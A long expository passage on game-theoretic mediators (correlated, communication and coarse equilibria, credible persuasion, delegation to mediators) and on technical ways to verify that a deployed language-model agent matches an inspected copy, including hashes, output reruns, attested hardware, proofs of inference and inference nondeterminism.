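Rose and Bill might prefer not to trust a mediator to advise them, but ordinary conversation can't replace one. Dodis and colleagues cite Imre Bárány's result that two players who merely talk before a game can get only payoffs that mixtures of Nash equilibria could provide. The result assumes that the players have unlimited computing power, so neither can hide anything from the other by encrypting it.

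Dodis and colleagues show that encryption overcomes the problem if the players' computing power is limited. Both players start with a public list of the three pairs of actions. Rose shuffles the list, encrypts every entry and sends it to Bill. He picks one pair at random, disguises her encrypted action so that she can't tell which pair it came from, and returns it. She decrypts it to learn her action. She then reveals Bill's action in every pair, in the shuffled order, and he reads the one from the pair he picked. Each must also prove that they followed the procedure, without revealing their secrets.

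A player may still cheat or walk away halfway through. Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player hold the cheater to his minimax payoff. In Chicken, Rose can do this by daring, which leaves Bill with 2 at best and gives her 7 if he yields. In other games, the punishment may hurt the punisher, which makes the threat empty. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) avoids empty threats for a class of rules that mix Nash equilibria, by using Nash equilibria as the punishments. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

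With more players, some can keep secrets from the others without encryption. In *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025), each player contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum serves as a seed that only two of them know. The paper's method can reproduce any correlated equilibrium in a game with at least five players. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that messages among *n* players can replace a trusted mediator if *n* is greater than 3*k*, where *k* is the largest number of players who might cheat together. Four players are therefore enough to guard against one cheating player.

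### Committing before the advice arrives

A player can also decide whether to follow a mediator before seeing its advice. *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (2014) distinguishes coarse correlated equilibrium from correlated equilibrium by this timing. In the coarse version, each player either commits to playing whatever action the mediator draws for them or chooses an action independently. The mediator's rule is an equilibrium if committing is best for each player when all the others commit.

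Forges and Ray give an example by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, with Rose choosing the row:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. Suppose a mediator instead draws one of the three outcomes on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, with probability 1/3 each. If both players commit, each expects 4. If Rose stays out while Bill commits, she expects 8/3 from always playing Top or always playing Middle, and 1 from always playing Bottom, so she does better by committing. The same is true for Bill.

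Advice alone would fail in this game. If the mediator told Rose to play Bottom, she would know that Bill was about to play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. The scheme works only if she has given up the option of switching.

In games where each player has only two actions, such as Chicken, having players commit before they see the mediator's advice adds no new equilibria. If Rose stays out and always dares, her action differs from the mediator's advice only when she would have been told to yield. She therefore gains by staying out exactly when she would gain by disobeying advice to yield. Likewise, she gains by always yielding exactly when she would gain by disobeying advice to dare.

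Coarse correlated equilibrium needs less secrecy but more assurance about the agents. The draw must stay hidden only until both players have committed, and can then be public. But each player needs assurance that the other player's agent is bound by its commitment. She must also know her own average payoff under the rule and how often the other player will take each action, so that she can compare committing with staying out.

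In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that enforceable commitments can support actions that no correlated equilibrium recommends. Two countries in their example dispute a sea route, and each can claim all or part of it. Claiming all of it is always worse for a country than claiming part, so no correlated equilibrium recommends it. But with an enforceable agreement, the countries can use full claims to share the route through a random draw. If the draw gives the first country 8 and the second −1 two thirds of the time, and the reverse otherwise, they average 5 and 2. The country that loses the draw could get 10 by switching to a partial claim, so courts or reputation must hold it to the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that public randomness or cryptographic coin flipping would let others verify afterwards that both countries played as agreed.

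People may be reluctant to commit in this way. Forges and Ray describe an experiment in which Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta used games and a rule much like Moulin and Vial's. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted the rule, although about 70% of participants accepted an equivalent lottery when the decision was theirs alone. One possible reason is that a player gets the best result in only one of the three outcomes.

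### Whose beliefs about the rule matter

Definitions of correlated equilibrium often assume that the rule is common knowledge, meaning that all players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. But Aumann points out that each player uses only his own probabilities to decide what to do. Rose needs to believe only that the rule meets her obedience conditions and that Bill will obey.

Rose's belief about Bill is hard to justify. Suppose both players know Aumann's rule, but Rose thinks Bill believes *q* is 0.8. She then expects him to dare regardless of his advice, so she always yields and the arrangement fails. If Rose predicts from Bill's rationality that he will obey, she must consider what he believes about the rule, what he believes about her beliefs, and so on.

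For artificial agents, a proof can end this regress. If Rose can prove that Bill's agent will follow every recommendation, and has binding for it, she no longer needs to consider Bill's beliefs. The owners therefore don't need common knowledge of the rule when each has a proof that the other's agent obeys.

Without such a proof, the other player's actual rate of obedience matters. In Chicken, a player advised to dare should do so only if the other obeys advice to yield at least two thirds of the time. Forges and Ray report an experiment by Bone and colleagues on a version of Chicken with payoffs of 14 each if both yield, 17 and 11 if one dares, and 2 each if both dare. The researchers drew each of the three recommended outcomes with probability 1/3 and chose the payoffs so that obeying either recommendation gained a player 3 on average if the other obeyed. Participants obeyed 75% of the time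 when advised to yield, but only 65% of the time when advised to dare. At those rates, a player advised to dare averaged 13.25 from either action and so gained nothing by obeying, whereas obeying advice to yield still gained 2.4 on average. This may partly explain the difference, although Forges and Ray warn that such behaviour is hard to interpret.

Players may also obey because they are wrong about the rule. If Rose and Bill both believe that *q* is 1/3 when it is really 0.9, they obey and get 5.85 each, more than any correlated equilibrium would give them, but this lasts only until one of them learns the real value of *q*.

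Aumann allowed for players who assign different probabilities to the same events, and called the result a subjective correlated equilibrium. One of his examples is a zero-sum game in which two players, Rose and Bill, can each play safe or choose one of two other actions, say heads or tails. If neither plays safe, Rose wins 9 from Bill when their choices match and loses 9 to him when they differ. If only one plays safe, that player wins 2 from the other. If both do, Rose wins 1.

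Now suppose a mediator privately tells each player to choose heads or tails. Rose believes that the recommendations match two thirds of the time, and Bill believes that they differ two thirds of the time. Each expects to win 3 by obeying and only 2 by playing safe, so both obey. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be right. If the recommendations in fact match half the time, both get 0 on average. So the players' beliefs can lead them to obey the mediator even when the arrangement isn't worth joining.

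Aumann defended the assumption that players start from the same probabilities. He argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) derive correlated equilibrium from a weaker version of that assumption, which requires only that nobody can make a certain profit from the players as a group. Rose and Bill would fail this test in the zero-sum game. An outsider could offer to pay Rose 1 if the recommendations match and collect 1.5 from her if they differ, and offer to pay Bill 1 if they differ and collect 1.5 from him if they match. Both would accept, and the outsider would make 0.5 whatever happened.

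## Mediators that take reports or act for the players

The mediator in Chicken needed no input from Rose and Bill, because it drew its advice from a fixed table. Many mediators also take reports or act for the players. A platform may ask a seller about a product before advising buyers, and an escrow service acts with the money it holds. To rely on such a mediator, players must know how its rule treats inputs it should never receive.

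### Lying first and disobeying afterwards

Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the communication equilibrium in the 1980s. Each player privately reports what it knows (its type) to a mediator. The mediator then draws a recommendation for each player from a distribution that depends on the reports, and tells each player only its own. The mediator's rule is a communication equilibrium if every player does best to report honestly and then obey when the others do too.

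*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* states the condition as a single inequality. In simplified form, it must hold for every true type *t*, every report *t*′ and every plan φ for replacing recommended actions with others:

expected payoff from reporting *t* and playing *a* ≥ expected payoff from reporting *t*′ and playing φ(*a*)

where *a* is whatever action the mediator recommends after the report. If each player has only one possible type, there is nothing to report, and the inequality reduces to the obedience conditions.

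Checking for lies and disobedience separately is not enough. Suppose Rose and a rival use the same pricing service. If Rose reports low costs, it recommends a low price to both, and if she reports high costs, it recommends a high price to both. Her costs are in fact low, and her profits are:

| | Rose obeys | Rose charges the other price |
|---|---|---|
| She reports low costs | 3 | 1 |
| She reports high costs | 2 | 5 |

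Rose loses if she lies and then obeys, or if she reports honestly and then disobeys. But if she lies and then disobeys, she undercuts a rival who is charging the high price and gets 5.

In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study these double deviations among competing firms. One of their motivating cases is RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In their model, if firms have private information about their costs, no mediator can get them to share anything useful. A firm with higher costs wants to charge more, but it gains less from its rivals' high prices because its margin is smaller. If the private information is about demand, a mediator can sometimes succeed, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator rewards firms that report low demand by sometimes telling them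 when all the others have reported low demand too, and in return these firms face lower prices from their rivals on average.

When costs are private, firms could have the mediator's complete code and a proof of everything it does and still not benefit from the mediator, because its rule depends on reports that firms have no reason to make honestly. Dai and Merotto also consider firms that decide whether to give the mediator access to their data before they know what the data will show. This removes the chance to lie, and in some markets it can raise joint profits when reports can't.

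### Committing to a rule and verifying its input

Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, separate the value of committing to a rule from the value of checking the facts that go into it. In their main example, a seller lists a product on a platform and knows whether it suits general users or specialists. There are three potential buyers, two general users and one specialist. The price is 1/3, and a product is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to any other. Each buyer therefore buys if the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. Let μ be the probability, in the buyers' eyes, that it suits specialists:

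| μ | Who buys | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | General users | 2 |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | Everyone | 3 |
| Above 2/3 | The specialist | 1 |

The seller cares only about sales. Suppose a quarter of products suit specialists, so μ starts at 1/4. If the seller talks to buyers directly, it will say whatever sells most, so every statement it uses must lead to the same number of sales. The best it can achieve is 2.

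A platform that can inspect the product does better. It always describes a specialist product as "unclear", and describes a general one as "unclear" two thirds of the time and "general" otherwise. After "unclear", which comes up three quarters of the time, μ is exactly 1/3, so all three buy. After "general", two buy. Average sales are therefore 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2 = 2.75.

This rule fails if the platform has to take the seller's word. The seller of a general product would average 2.67 sales by being honest and get 3 by claiming that it suits specialists. Every product would then be "unclear", the word would tell buyers nothing, and sales would fall back to 2. The best rule for unverified reports is this one:

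| Seller's report | Platform announces "general" | Platform announces "unclear" | Platform announces "specialist" | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits general users | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Suits specialists | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |

Both reports lead to the same expected sales, so the seller has no reason to lie. The announcement "specialist" brings only one sale, but without the risk of that announcement, the seller would gain from a false report.

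Corrao and Dai show that honesty requires zero covariance between the buyers' belief and the seller's payoff. If *p* is the initial probability and *v* is the seller's payoff after an announcement, the condition is:

Cov(μ, *v*) = E[(μ − *p*)*v*] = 0

In words, the seller must not do systematically better, or worse, when buyers think the product is more likely to suit specialists. If it did better, a seller with a general product would claim to have a specialist one, since that report makes high values of μ more likely. The three announcements occur with probabilities 3/8, 9/16 and 1/16, and lead to beliefs of 0, 1/3 and 1. The sum is therefore:

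3/8 × (−1/4) × 2 + 9/16 × 1/12 × 3 + 1/16 × 3/4 × 1 = 0

For the rule that needs inspection, the covariance is 1/16. Direct talk has to meet a stricter condition, that *v* never varies at all.

Corrao and Dai prove that whenever a verified rule beats direct talk, it also beats committing to any rule based on unverified reports. The proof shifts probability towards the announcements that give the seller an above-average payoff. In the example, this means multiplying the probability of each announcement by 1 + ⅔(*v* − 2.5). Because the covariance is zero, the average belief stays at 1/4, so a platform that can inspect products can achieve the new probabilities. They are 1/4, 3/4 and 0, the same as under the verified rule. The theorem assumes that the seller's payoff depends only on what buyers do, and it can fail otherwise.

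Verification benefits whoever designs the rule, but not necessarily the buyers. The buyers' combined gain under the verified rule is about 0.83, the same as if they learned nothing, because no buyer learns anything worth acting on. Under the rule for unverified reports, their combined gain is 0.92, because general users sometimes learn that they should not buy.

### Reports that nobody should send

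To choose a report, the seller has to know both rows of the platform's table, including the row for a product it doesn't have. The buyers also need to know the table to understand what "unclear" means.

They also need to know there is no third row. Suppose the platform's form accepts a further answer, "suits everyone", and the code always turns it into "unclear". No honest seller would give that answer, but any seller who finds it will use it, and buyers will again learn nothing from "unclear". Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, stress that a communication equilibrium must withstand every message a player might send, including those honest players never send. A proof about the platform must therefore cover every input its code accepts.

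The report must also stay confidential. If buyers could see it, a seller who admitted having a specialist product would make one sale, and one who claimed a general product would make two. All sellers would then claim a general product, and sales would be 2, as with direct talk. Corrao and Dai suggest using a smart contract, a program that executes automatically, as the mediator. Nobody should be able to alter the contract or recover its input from its output. To verify reports as well, it would need an oracle, a connection to outside data that confirms them. In the example, an oracle is worth 0.25 sales per product to the seller.

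Sometimes sellers can supply the proof themselves. Zhang and Sandholm study certification equilibria, in which players can prove some of what they report. In the version they call full certification, players can't lie but may stay silent. The platform could then use the verified rule, as long as it also announced "general" whenever a seller was silent. A silent seller would make 2 sales, while one who gave proof would average at least 2.67, so every seller would give proof. If the platform instead announced "unclear" after silence, sellers of general products would stay silent and the rule would fail. The rule therefore depends on how the platform would respond to silence, even though no seller would stay silent under it.

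### Mediators that play for those who delegate

The same dependence is central when a mediator acts for the players. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed a reliable mediator that asks players for the right to play on their behalf but can't force anyone to take part. The players who delegate form a coalition, and the mediator's rule gives a joint distribution over the members' actions for every possible coalition. With two players, the rule has to cover three cases: only Rose delegates, only Bill does, or both do.

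In the cap game, let the mediator hand over both caps if both players delegate, and keep the cap of anyone who delegates alone. With Rose's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | Bill hands over his cap | Bill keeps it | Bill delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose hands over her cap | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| Rose keeps it | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rose delegates | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Bill does, Rose does at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself. The mediator holds the conditional commitment for both of them, so she has to know the mediator's rule, but she doesn't need Bill's code, a forecast of his move or any belief about his reasoning.

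That includes the rule for cases that never arise when both delegate. Suppose the mediator hands over a lone delegator's cap with probability *r*. If Rose delegates and Bill keeps his cap, he gets 3*r* on average, but he would get 2 if he delegated too. Both players delegating is therefore an equilibrium only if *r* is at most 2/3.

| Mediator's rule when only one player delegates | Payoff from keeping a cap while the other delegates | Is it an equilibrium for both to delegate? |
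|---|---|---|
| Keep the cap | 0 | Yes |
| Hand it over half the time | 1.5 | Yes |
| Always hand it over | 3 | No |

If both players have delegated in each of the last thousand games, the mediator has exchanged the caps every time, whichever of the three rules it follows. Rose therefore cannot learn from the record which rule she faces, however many such games it contains. She could find out by reading the rule or by running a copy of the mediator with herself as the only delegator. With 25 players, there are more than 33 million possible coalitions, so testing them all may be impractical unless the rule depends only on how many players delegate, which leaves 25 cases.

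*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tells the language models in its marketplace what the mediator will do if both parties to a trade delegate and if only one does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "public mediators", whose full plan the players know in advance. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models proposed mediators, voted on them and then played. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.70 with mediation. It reached 1.00 after replicator dynamics had favoured the more successful models. The weakest model, GPT-4o, scored 0.24. It sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable.

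Players who know a mediator's plan may still not use it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium even with a mediator. In the cap game, for example, if Bill keeps his cap, Rose gets 0 whether she delegates or keeps hers.

### What trained mediators learned

People can write a mediator's rule for a small game by hand. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) instead trained neural networks to act as mediators, alongside agents that were learning whether to delegate. Their "naive" mediator maximised the total payoff of the players who delegated, which was enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both delegated but about 1% when only one did.

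With three players, the naive mediator allowed free-riding. In the public goods game, a contribution of one unit gave each of the three players 2/3. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The naive mediator contributed for any two players who delegated, so the third gained more by staying out, and agents delegated only 66% of the time.

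Ivanov and colleagues then trained a "constrained" mediator, with added terms that made joining worthwhile and staying out unprofitable. In theory, it should contribute with probability 3/4 when exactly two players delegate, which gives a player who stays out an expected reward of 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as from joining. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.774, and agents delegated 92% of the time. With 10 and 25 players, the naive mediator achieved almost nothing, while the constrained one achieved more than 80% of the possible reward.

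The learned rule is close to the ideal, but at 0.774 it is slightly too high to make joining the better choice. A player who expects the other two to delegate gains 1.03 by staying out and just under 1 by joining. As with commitments that followers estimate from a sample, a rule with some margin would be safer. At 0.6, the player would expect only 0.8 from staying out.

Players need to know a mediator's rule even when they know its goal is benevolent. In another game, mutual defection gave each player 1 and mutual cooperation gave each 2, but the second player could sacrifice itself, leaving it with 0 and giving the first player 5. The naive mediator learned to choose the sacrifice because it produced a total payoff of 5, compared with 4 for cooperation, and the second player almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and sacrifice 40%. This gave the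 second player about 1.2, enough to make it delegate 98% of the time.

The length of the delegation matters too. In a ten-round version of the public goods game with three players, the naive mediator achieved 15% of the possible reward when agents could leave after each round, and 96% when they had to delegate for all ten rounds. A player should therefore ask both what the mediator will do and how long it will control the player's actions.

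### When observers see only the mix of messages

So far, the mediator has had no reason to break its own rule, but a school that grades its students or an agency that rates debt does. Outsiders usually can't see how such an institution assigns each grade, but they can often see how many of each grade it gives.

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask which promises hold under these conditions. The sender can switch to another rule undetected if it produces the same overall mix of messages. They call a rule credible if the sender can't gain from any such switch, given how the receivers respond.

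In their first example, a dealer grades used cars, of which 30% are good and 70% bad. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one, so he buys only if the chance of a good car is at least half. The dealer gets 2 for any car sold, 1 for keeping a good car and 0 for keeping a bad one. The dealer's best promise is to pass all the good cars and just enough bad ones to make the passed cars half good. But it can secretly fail the good cars and pass bad ones in their place:

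| Per 100 cars | Promised rule | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good cars that pass | 30 | 0 |
| Bad cars that pass | 30 | 60 |
| All cars that pass | 60 | 60 |
| Dealer's total payoff | 120 | 150 |
| Buyers' total payoff | 0 | −60 |

Buyers see 60 passes and 40 fails either way. They foresee the switch and buy nothing, which leaves the dealer with 30. Lin and Liu show that no other grading rule would lead to sales, because any rule under which some cars sold would tempt the dealer in the same way.

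The same promise still holds if the sender is a school and the buyers are employers. Suppose the school gets 2 for placing a good student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for a student without a job. Under the promised rule, it places 30 good and 30 weak students out of every 100, which earns it 30 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 90. Replacing the good students with weak ones would earn it only 60.

Checking one swap at a time is enough in both examples. If the dealer exchanges the grades of a good car that passed and a bad car that failed, its payoff from the two rises from 2 + 0 to 1 + 2. For the school, the same exchange lowers the payoff from 2 + 0 to 0 + 1. In general, Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when no cycle of exchanges benefits the sender. If *u*(θ, *a*) is the sender's payoff when a case of quality θ leads to action *a*, then for every list of cases that occur under the rule,

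*u*(θ₁, *a*₁) + … + *u*(θₙ, *a*ₙ) ≥ *u*(θ₁, *a*₂) + … + *u*(θₙ, *a*₁)

If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality, the two sides are always equal and every promise holds. This applies to Corrao and Dai's seller, which cares only about sales. If it sells many products and buyers can see the mix of announcements, it can achieve 2.75 sales without a platform that inspects anything. Calling every product "unclear" would raise the share of that announcement from 75% to 100%, and buyers would notice. But the seller does equally well if it swaps labels between products, so even a small side payment for mislabelling could lead it to break the promise.

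To trust the car dealer, buyers need evidence that connects grades to quality. If the promise holds, the chance that ten inspected passed cars are all bad is about one in a thousand, so buyers could easily catch a complete switch. But if the dealer swaps only a tenth of the good cars, 45% of the passed cars are good instead of 50%, and buyers would have to inspect about 400 of them for that gap to equal two standard errors. Having the dealer's grading program would help only if buyers could also check the quality data the dealer enters into it.

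## Obtaining each grade for a trained neural network

Bill could give Rose a copy of his language model to study and then deploy a different one. A careful party therefore asks for binding before asking for the ability to run the agent, evidence about its behaviour, or proofs.

### Tying the inspected copy to the one that acts

Owners have ordinary reasons to switch models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company can save money at its customers' expense, such as answering with a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, using a cheaper hidden prompt or sending a cached reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools.

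The objection disappears if the inspected copy is also the one that acts. Rose and Bill could both upload their agents to a machine that neither controls, which is roughly what a program game assumes. But they must then trust the machine's operator. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such an operator could take a bribe to misreport an agent's parameters at little risk, because no single agent could prove the cheating.

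If Bill keeps the agent on his own server, he can at least publish a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint like the one that sealed the players' random numbers. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so Rose can check that her copy is the same file by computing its hash and comparing it with Bill's. But the hash can't show her which file his server loads, so the other methods of binding add evidence about what ran.

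One method is to rerun some of the agent's outputs. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the server uses random numbers to pick one. Karvonen and colleagues have the server and the checker use the same seed, so both generate the same random numbers. In the method they study, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "accept" scores 2.0 and "refuse" scores 1.8, and the seed produces 0.1 for "accept" and 0.5 for "refuse". The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the server should answer "refuse". A checker with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation. If the server answered "accept", the checker records a gap of 0.2.

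Rounding causes occasional gaps on honest servers too, but more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in these tests. The method detected servers that had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. With 300 tokens, it gave a server using compressed weights a more suspicious score than an honest server in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Checking also takes less compute than generating, since a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

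However, a single token rarely provides enough evidence, and a broken promise may consist of one word. Suppose an agent has 1,000 interactions and a checker reruns 50 of them at random, each with enough text to expose a substitute model. If the owner used another model in 100 of the interactions, the checker will almost certainly catch at least one. If he used it once, the chance of catching it is 5%, and the checker finds out only afterwards. The checker also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which Song notes customers of a closed model never have.

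### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that a client can check this certificate before sending anything, and that auditors can compare it with published fingerprints of the source code. Rose can therefore learn, before she has to move, which agent will act, and Bill can keep his weights secret.

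Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which the protection reduced throughput by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The protection also allows an agent to commit to forgetting, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose in *Conditional Recall*. A seller could reveal a secret to a buyer's agent inside the protected area, knowing that the agent will delete it if they reach no deal. The seller in the earlier example, who feared revealing her cost of 40, could do this.

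In return, everyone has to trust the chip maker's keys and design. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover secrets from a chip's timing or its pattern of memory access. In November 2026, the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which offers only attested inference. Three providers are too few for a comparison with ordinary hosting, but a client who relies on a certificate should ask which parts of the service it covers.

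### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can replace trust in the chip. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that *A* times *B* equals *C*, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r*, compute *A*(*Br*) and compare it with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, this check takes about *n*² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³. Practical systems use more elaborate versions that don't require the verifier to have the tables.

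In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proofs had reached models the size of GPT-2. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for open models. Song's FlashProve-Next, from the same month, proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation.

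| System | Model | Proving speed | Cost relative to running the model | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 111 tokens a second on one H100 | 70–95 times | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41–50 times | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | One reply in about 570 seconds | About 103 times | 8 MiB |

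The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a large contract but prohibitive for a chat service.

Both FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic varies between machines. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An owner who uses these proofs must therefore deploy the whole-number version, and Rose must study that version too. By default, FlashProve checks one token per proof and doesn't check random sampling. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the stopping point, but its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of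 them would reveal a closed model's weights.

FlashProve-Next keeps the model's ordinary arithmetic and hides the weights, but its default settings tolerate a reply in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. That limit deters a company from routinely serving a cheaper model, but it would be useless for a promise that depends on one word. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter spot check. The server commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens the values along a path through the network, and the client checks them in 12 milliseconds.

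All these proofs arrive after the reply, but a commitment has to hold beforehand. An escrow program can solve this problem if it acts only on instructions that come with a valid proof that the committed model produced them. Bill could still run another model, but its instructions would have no effect. He could also rerun the committed model until he liked the answer, so the escrow program must fix the input and the seed, and specify what happens if no instruction arrives in time. Sable already derives its seed partly from a number that the client chooses.

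(Despite its name, a proof of inference provides binding for a single run, not the proof grade.)

### Prompt, tools, memory and updates

Each method can cover the weights and still miss something else that determines the agent's action.

| Method | Prompt | Tools | Memory | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | A new model has a new hash, but the owner can switch without announcing it |
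| Rerunning outputs | Covered if the owner discloses it | The checker takes their results as given | Covered if the owner discloses it | Detectable in outputs checked after the change |
| Attested hardware | Covered if the certificate includes it | Covered only if they run inside the protected area | Covered only if the hardware also protects stored data | The certificate changes, so the client must check again |
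| Proof of inference | Covered if the proof includes it or a commitment to it | The proof takes their results as given | Covered if it is part of the proved input | The new model fails against the old commitment |

Tools are the hardest part. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider can run the advertised model but feed it invented tool results to steer what it does next. They note that existing proofs cover only the computation of a single inference. Song commits hidden prompts and conversation state, but explicitly leaves out whether external tool results are true. If Bill's agent promises to hand over his cap once Rose's has arrived, and learns of the arrival from Bill's own database, Bill can break the promise without changing the model.

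If an agent made its promise in conversation, the promise is in its stored notes, not its weights. Restoring a backup from the day before would therefore produce an agent that has the right hash but has never made the promise. Updates are easier to handle because the parties can name a version and an expiry date, and the escrow program can refuse any other version until that date.

These methods are new. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review of tools for checking compliance with a treaty on AI training, concludes that they aren't ready to deploy.

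### Why identical weights can give different answers

Suppose Rose has the weights, the prompt and the code, and knows that Bill will use exactly these. Her copy may still answer differently from his, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

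A graphics chip splits long sums into parts in a way that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it is processing together), so the results can differ slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, set to always pick the highest-scoring token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9% between 12 hardware and software configurations.

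Little of this variation is random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified software on rented chips and got bit-identical results whenever the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size were the same. The only exceptions were a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they finish. The content of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters as several Nvidia chips would compute it. A checker who knows the configuration can therefore demand an exact match, and the only extra information the owner has to record for each pass is the batch size.

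In the earlier function, the configuration is part of the code and the batch size is part of the input. An owner who can choose the batch size after seeing Rose's offer could use it like a second seed to tip a nearly tied decision.

Engineers can also remove the dependence on batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. This method is slower. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%, and *CoRun* (2026) found that some individual operations took two to six times as long. Newer systems try to avoid this slowdown. *CoRun* controls how the server schedules requests, and *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, checks it against a reproducible calculation and redoes any part that differs.

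Reproducibility across chips is harder. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results only within one deployment, and it treats each chip architecture as a separate deployment. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of the computation, and those layers then produced identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chips, but the rest of the model can still produce different results. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known comparable fix that has been evaluated.

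Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used a different prompt. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between chips. An observer should compare the complete inputs before attributing differences to the hardware.

Someone can therefore get the execution grade for a text model exactly by matching the owner's configuration. On other hardware she gets a close approximation, which is enough if the promised action scores far above the alternatives. She should check the margin between their scores as well as the answer.

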